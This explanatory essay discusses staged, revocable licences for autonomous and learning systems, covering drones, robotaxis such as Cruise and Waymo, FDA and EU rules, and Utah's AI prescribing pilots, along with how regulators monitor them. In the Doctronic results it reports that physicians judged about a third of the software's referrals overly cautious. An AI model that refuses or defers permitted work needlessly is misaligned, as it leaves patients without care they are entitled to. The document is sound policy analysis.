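Service records contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the result is usually a wreck and an inquiry, but outsiders are less likely to learn of an unnecessary pull-up. The system records data on every activation, yet neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin gives a rate of false pull-ups with its count of saves. The sepsis alarm's misses were much harder to notice than its false alerts.

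Waymo's school-bus record may look worse than its record on other hazards simply because outsiders can check it. School buses, unusually, carry their own cameras, whereas no comparable camera records a robotaxi that brakes too late for a cyclist and misses by half a metre.

Two independent records of the same events can be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes, the company's logs record 30, and 12 appear in both. The cameras caught 12 of the 30 passes in the logs, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all passes, the true total is 20/0.4, or 50. Together the two records list 38 different passes, so about 12 are in neither. If both records tend to miss the same difficult cases, the true total is higher. The method needs case-by-case records from both sides, and an operator has little to gain by publishing its own.

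Poor records can also keep a good cage out of service. Shapiro writes that Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed that study and found that it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. He obtained the hours and redid the analysis. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. The first F-16s received the system 11 years later.

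## Licences that widen, narrow or lapse with the evidence

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways because of a fault it cannot yet fix. A licence can make such restrictions routine. An authority permits only the tasks and conditions for which it has good evidence, extends the permission as evidence accumulates, and narrows it if the system or its surroundings change for the worse.

### A claim, evidence and an argument

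Tate and colleagues developed their licensing scheme at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US Department of Defense. They modelled it on the driver's licence, which covers certain vehicles on public roads but not, for example, a bus. The licensing authority relies on evidence such as the driver's age, a course and a road test, none of which proves that the driver will never crash.

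Under their scheme, developers make a "dependability case" for each property that matters, such as safety, reliability or resistance to hacking. For the reconnaissance drone, a case might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- Claim: in light wind over flat ground, the drone hits an obstacle on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000.
- Evidence: the drone made 3,000 test flights in those conditions without a collision.
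- Argument: if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 flights would produce at least one collision about 95% of the time or more. The test flights resemble the planned ones, and the drone has not changed since.

A broad claim, such as "the drone will not crash into obstacles", depends on narrower ones, such as "the drone can detect man-made structures in flight", which need their own evidence. This evidence may be a proof about the design, a test result, an earlier certified claim or a record of service in similar conditions. Tate and colleagues would even consider the developer's track record.

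Some kinds of evidence stay valid longer than others. If the developers retrain the drone's route planner, the 3,000 flights are evidence only about the old planner, but a proof about the safety cage still holds if the cage hasn't changed.

### An executable standard of good behaviour

The authority needs a single standard to compare a system's behaviour in simulation, in tests and in service. Tate and colleagues call this standard a normative oracle. It consists of a description of good and bad behaviour, a method for comparing the system's actual behaviour with that description, and a way to express the result. Where possible, engineers write the oracle as a program.

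An oracle is easier to build than a controller because it only evaluates actions and does not choose them. For example, it is easier to recognise that a vehicle is stuck than to choose a good path through rough ground. Some oracles make simple checks, such as whether the airspeed is within 3% of its target. Others depend on the judgement of human experts and may be impossible to run during a flight.

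Developers sometimes build an oracle's check into the product, where it becomes a monitor. They then need a new, independent standard for the monitor. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. The developers had made a check on data-packet alignment part of an error-handling routine, but they set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

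### From the first licence to a recall

The authority can grant the first licence once the system is dependable in a set of conditions broad enough to be useful. An unmanned aircraft intended for surveillance by day and night in all weathers might start with daytime flights in fair weather and low wind. Data from those flights count towards a wider licence. The authority may grant it because the system has improved, or because testers have found other conditions in which the existing version works well. Remote control and full autonomy may also need separate licences, since it is easier to show that a system is dependable in some modes than in others.

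A licence for a learning system has to cover the learning too. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues say that such a licence will generally limit how much the system may learn and where it may apply what it has learned. In their example, an aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing could learn to brake more gently and use more runway, which is sensible at a large airport but dangerous at a small one. A licence could therefore cap the length of runway the aircraft may use. Opponents could also exploit the learning by using minor encounters to train the system into behaviour they can take advantage of in an important one.

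Testing continues after release, at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. One such event is the system's decisions departing from the oracle's standard more often than before. If the drone departed from the standard in 1% of decisions during testing and now does so in 3%, the authority may recall it. The new tests may support a wider licence, a narrower one or one for different conditions. If the new licence is narrower, the developers may be able to reset the system to the version they first released.

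A reset undoes only changes within the system. The restored model would also make errors with November's camera pod, because it learned from flights without the pod.

### What was missing in 2016

Tate and colleagues concluded that methods were not yet ready for systems that learn, because several problems remained unsolved. Nobody had a reliable way to turn plain-language requirements into standards a computer could check. It was unclear how to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system, or how much confidence a mixed body of evidence justified. Methods for testing a learning system after release were also inadequate.

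Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Language models can help draft formal rules, anytime-valid tests allow continuous checks for drift, and the aviation standard F3269 accepts an uncertifiable controller inside a trusted safety cage. *SafeAdapt* can keep updates within a safe range, though only in small simulated worlds.

Combining the evidence is still hard because contracts between learned and conventional components are still a subject of research. The 2016 conclusion now seems too pessimistic for a model that developers retrain at intervals and enclose in a verified safety cage, but it still seems about right for a system that learns during use in an open environment.

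### Learning while certifying

The 2016 scheme assumes that the authority can largely define good behaviour in advance. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues expect developers and regulators to discover part of the definition along the way. In their scheme, the authority certifies pairs of a use and a context, such as "deliver parcels" and "in a suburb", and revises the list as evidence arrives.

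The testing process has three stages. Early-phase testing happens in a laboratory or simulation, often before anyone has built the system. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into difficult real situations under close control to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the certified pairs, where ordinary users may reveal that the system's measure of success differs from theirs. A project can move forward or back between stages.

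The paper's example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection. If it lands on a delivery robot on the ground, it causes an accident. The requirement is

¬Crash U Goal,

which means that no crash happens before the drone reaches its goal. The drone loses its connection with probability p₁ at each step and, once grounded, regains it with probability p₂. At first the designers assume that the two are equal, and a model-checking program finds that the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designers return to the model and recalculate.

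The result can become a condition of the permit, for instance that p₁ must not exceed 0.15. A suburb might meet this condition while a city centre does not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers or let the drone land on roofs, out of the robot's way. If the drone can land on roofs, it succeeds whatever p₁ and p₂ are, but it may wait there for a very long time, so the designers have to add its battery to the model.

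Checking such a condition takes a fair amount of data. If the drone loses its connection in 12 of 100 trials, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so the regulator cannot tell whether it is within the limit. With 120 losses in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to 10% to 14%.

Bakirtzis and colleagues cite drug approval as proof that the staged approach can work, because the FDA first allows limited uses and broadens them as studies accumulate. They acknowledge that the FDA's procedures would not transfer directly to software. One large difference is that a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Their drone example is a small grid model, which illustrates the method but does not test whether regulators could run it.

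A regulator who can revise the definition of success after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one that the system already meets. Writing down the reason for each revision before the next round of tests would help.

### Change plans and permits

Regulators have adopted parts of these schemes, mostly for models that stay locked between updates. In the FDA's change plans, the maker of a medical device describes the changes it intends to make, their risks, and how it will retrain and test each new version. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan and passes its tests. Any other significant change needs a fresh review. In effect, the FDA authorises a range of future versions, using tests that the maker proposed before anyone knew what the drift would look like.

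The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. The duties are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

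Aviation regulators distinguish models that have finished learning from models that are still learning. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "learned" and "learning" AI. EASA's proposal goes further and would exclude learning from certified operations.

California's permits for driverless cars are the clearest example of a licence that was widened and then suspended. In August 2023 state regulators allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless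 permits on 24 October.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise self-driving vehicles and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government planned to start pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Who holds most of the data | How permission can be cut |
|---|---|---|---|
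| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan | The maker | The FDA can order a halt to distribution, though most recalls are voluntary |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification or a serious incident | The provider | Authorities can set a deadline for correction or withdrawal |
| California permits | A crash or other sign of unreasonable risk | The company | The DMV can suspend a permit at once |
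| British Act | An incident or a failure to meet the conditions | The company | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| EASA proposal | An update to the model | The maker and the operator | EASA can ground aircraft by emergency directive |

The legal power to act immediately does not guarantee a fast response. Cruise's suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV did not have the full video for the first 11 days.

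### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has built a staged licence for medical software, though the state does not call it one. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company, for a limited time, if the agency responsible for that rule also signs the agreement. In October 2026 a pilot began in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits specified tasks under specified conditions and ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it. It expressly withholds any endorsement.

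According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known reason to avoid the drugs. These "hard stops" work like a safety cage if the patient answers correctly and the software interprets the photographs correctly.

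Supervision then loosens in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's FAQ describe the stages differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| Second | The software prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review decisions weekly |
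| Third | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% of cases every month |

A fault can affect more patients under weekly review than under daily review. If the software issues 20 prescriptions a day and a fault appears just after a review, then under weekly review about 140 patients receive prescriptions before a physician looks at the decisions, compared with about 20 under daily review.

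Under the FAQ, the software can leave the first stage only if it reaches at least 95% agreement with the physicians, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases.

One hundred patients alone would be a weak test of that threshold. If each patient receives one prescription, software that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run would still reach 95 agreements out of 100 about 18% of the time. Software with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. With 500 patients, the 92% system would pass less than 1% of the time, so requiring hundreds of cases is a considerable improvement.

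Rare harm is harder to rule out. If none of the first 600 patients suffers a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Among 10,000 later patients, that rate would mean about 50 serious reactions. Restricting the software to mild skin treatments probably does more to prevent such harm than the patient thresholds do.

The third stage is also slow to reveal drift. If physicians audit 100 of 1,000 prescriptions each month and the share of wrong ones rises from 2% to 4%, the cumulative-sum test described earlier needs about 780 labelled cases to detect the change. Collecting them would take nearly eight months of a 12-month pilot.

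The rules require a much faster response to sudden failures. The company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and restores full physician review. The state can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Results from an older pilot

Nolla's pilot follows one with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

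In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards and calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials refused, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it can't justify moving to the next one. Also in April, Eric Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) called the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulators.

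Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28% it declined to renew and referred the case to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with the software in about 85% of cases.

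A second physician reviewed the recommended renewals on which the first had asked for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure from 91% to 97%. This procedure could raise the software's score but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. Some of those approvals may have been mistakes, especially since physicians who can see a recommendation may be inclined to accept it.

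The figures also show why it is hard to choose a threshold. Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. If two competent physicians agree on only 91% of cases, a 95% threshold is higher than a human colleague would reach, and software could meet it by copying the reviewers' habits. A disagreement over a missing blood-pressure reading is also much less serious than a missed drug interaction. The state does consider severity. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, noted that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

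Utah has since narrowed the licence in response to experience, before allowing the software to renew any prescription alone. At first, Doctronic could apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the state still has to approve the move. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have produced only about 25 reviewed prescriptions per group. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the permitted list.

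Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026. The state may grant up to two 12-month extensions, each of which requires a decision. With an automatic end date, the company must show that the permission should continue, rather than the regulator having to show that it should stop, as under a permanent licence.

### When the licensed version no longer exists

A licence rests on evidence about a particular version of a system, but a system that learns may have replaced that version by the time the licence is issued. The drone's 3,000 test flights would take 60 days at 50 flights a day. If the drone updated itself every week, it would go through eight updates in that time, and the test results would not describe any single version.

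Doctronic's pilot has a milder version of the problem. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. After such a change, the 91% agreement rate would describe the earlier settings. The newly approved cases would be ones the system would previously have referred as doubtful, so they may well be harder than average.

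The simplest approach is to license one version and require a new licensing decision for each update. This works for software that developers update a few times a year, and it is roughly what EASA proposes. But it prevents the system from learning during use, and it delays repairs as well as other updates.

Another approach is to license a range of versions. The FDA's change plans do this with tests that every update has to pass, and Tate and colleagues would do it by limiting what the system may learn. The range needs a boundary that someone can check. "Minor improvements" is too vague, but "at least 90% sensitivity on a test set that the developers have never seen" is usable if the test set still resembles current patients.

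An authority could also restore full supervision for a short time after each update. If the software issues 20 prescriptions a day, physicians could check a new version's first 100 decisions in five days, which would catch a gross error but not a rare one. Utah's FAQ lists failures, breaches and adverse events as triggers for a return to full review, but not a new version of the model. The agreement does require Nolla to follow its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment, so whether an update needs approval depends on how precisely the proposal describes the software.

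None of these replies deals with drift caused by changes outside the system. The sepsis alarm in Michigan became unreliable when the mix of patients changed, and a rule that required review only of new versions would have missed the problem. Reviews therefore have to take place at set intervals and when monitoring data warrant them, as well as when a new version is released.

### When the licensee holds the data

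Regulators rarely run their own monitors. They depend on the company to collect the data, choose what to report and notice when something has gone wrong, even though the company loses money if its licence is narrowed.

The Cruise case shows how this can fail. According to the DMV, at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise showed its staff video of the collision but not of the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this account. The DMV said that it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It imposed the suspension 11 days later, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

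Utah also began by relying on information from the company it was overseeing. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report monthly on the number of renewals accepted and denied, the rates of agreement with physicians, a random sample of cases and any complaints. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The company must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who falls ill and goes to a hospital may never tell the company. In that case, the 24-hour deadline in the newer rules might never start to run.

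Outside checks can take fairly little work. If a company reports 96% agreement when the true rate is 90%, an audit of 100 random cases would probably expose the discrepancy, because it would find 95 or more agreements only about 6% of the time. Utah has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic and now wants third parties to validate the reported data. Nolla's agreement allows the company to share individual records with approved auditors, with patients' identities removed. An earlier outside team tested Doctronic's software by trying to make it misbehave and found possible weaknesses, though the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm.

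Auditors can recheck only the cases in a company's records. Finding unreported harm requires a source the company does not control, such as hospital admissions or pharmacists' reports. School-bus cameras were such a source in Waymo's case. A 2024 California law also lets police issue notices, from July 2026, when a driverless car breaks traffic rules.

The law can also punish concealment. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information when seeking or holding an authorisation. Utah tries to remove one incentive for concealment. Its agreements treat a referral to a physician as the software working correctly, and a company is supposed to gain nothing by making fewer referrals. The incentive is hard to remove completely, though, when the product's appeal is that patients don't have to wait for a physician.

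Tate and colleagues raised a version of this objection about the monitor and the switching logic, asking who would "guard the guardians", and answered that engineers must verify both by other means. Such verification helps with faulty monitors, but even a correct monitor is of little use to a regulator who never sees its output.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Utah says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. A company could therefore meet every condition of its state permission and still lack federal permission it needs.

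### Have licences reduced harm?

No published study appears to have measured whether licences that change with the evidence reduce harm from autonomous systems. The 2016 framework and dynamic certification are proposals. Suspending a permit prevents crashes by the suspended cars, but the effect on overall safety depends on how people travel instead.

Utah's pilots may eventually provide some evidence. About three months after Doctronic's software went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Most measures of patient outcomes were to come in later stages. The main measure so far, agreement with physicians, is a proxy for safety.

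Measuring harm directly would take far more patients. If 1 in 1,000 patients suffers serious harm under ordinary care, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Nolla's first two stages cover 600. Even a trial that large would measure only the effect of the software. To measure the effect of the licence, researchers would have to compare staged release with immediate release of the same software, which few authorities would allow.

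The nearest evidence comes from human drivers. Many places first give teenagers a restricted licence, often with limits on night driving and passengers, and studies have generally found fewer crashes among young drivers after such schemes began. Part of the reason is that the teenagers drive less in risky conditions, and a drone kept on the ground in high wind would avoid crashes in the same way. However, the comparison is limited because a software update can change a drone's abilities overnight.

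Under Utah's revised rule for Doctronic, each group of medicines now advances separately, so the state could compare patients' outcomes for groups of medicines that have left full review with outcomes for those still under it. The medicines that advance first may be the safest or the most common, so the state would also have to compare each group with its own earlier record.
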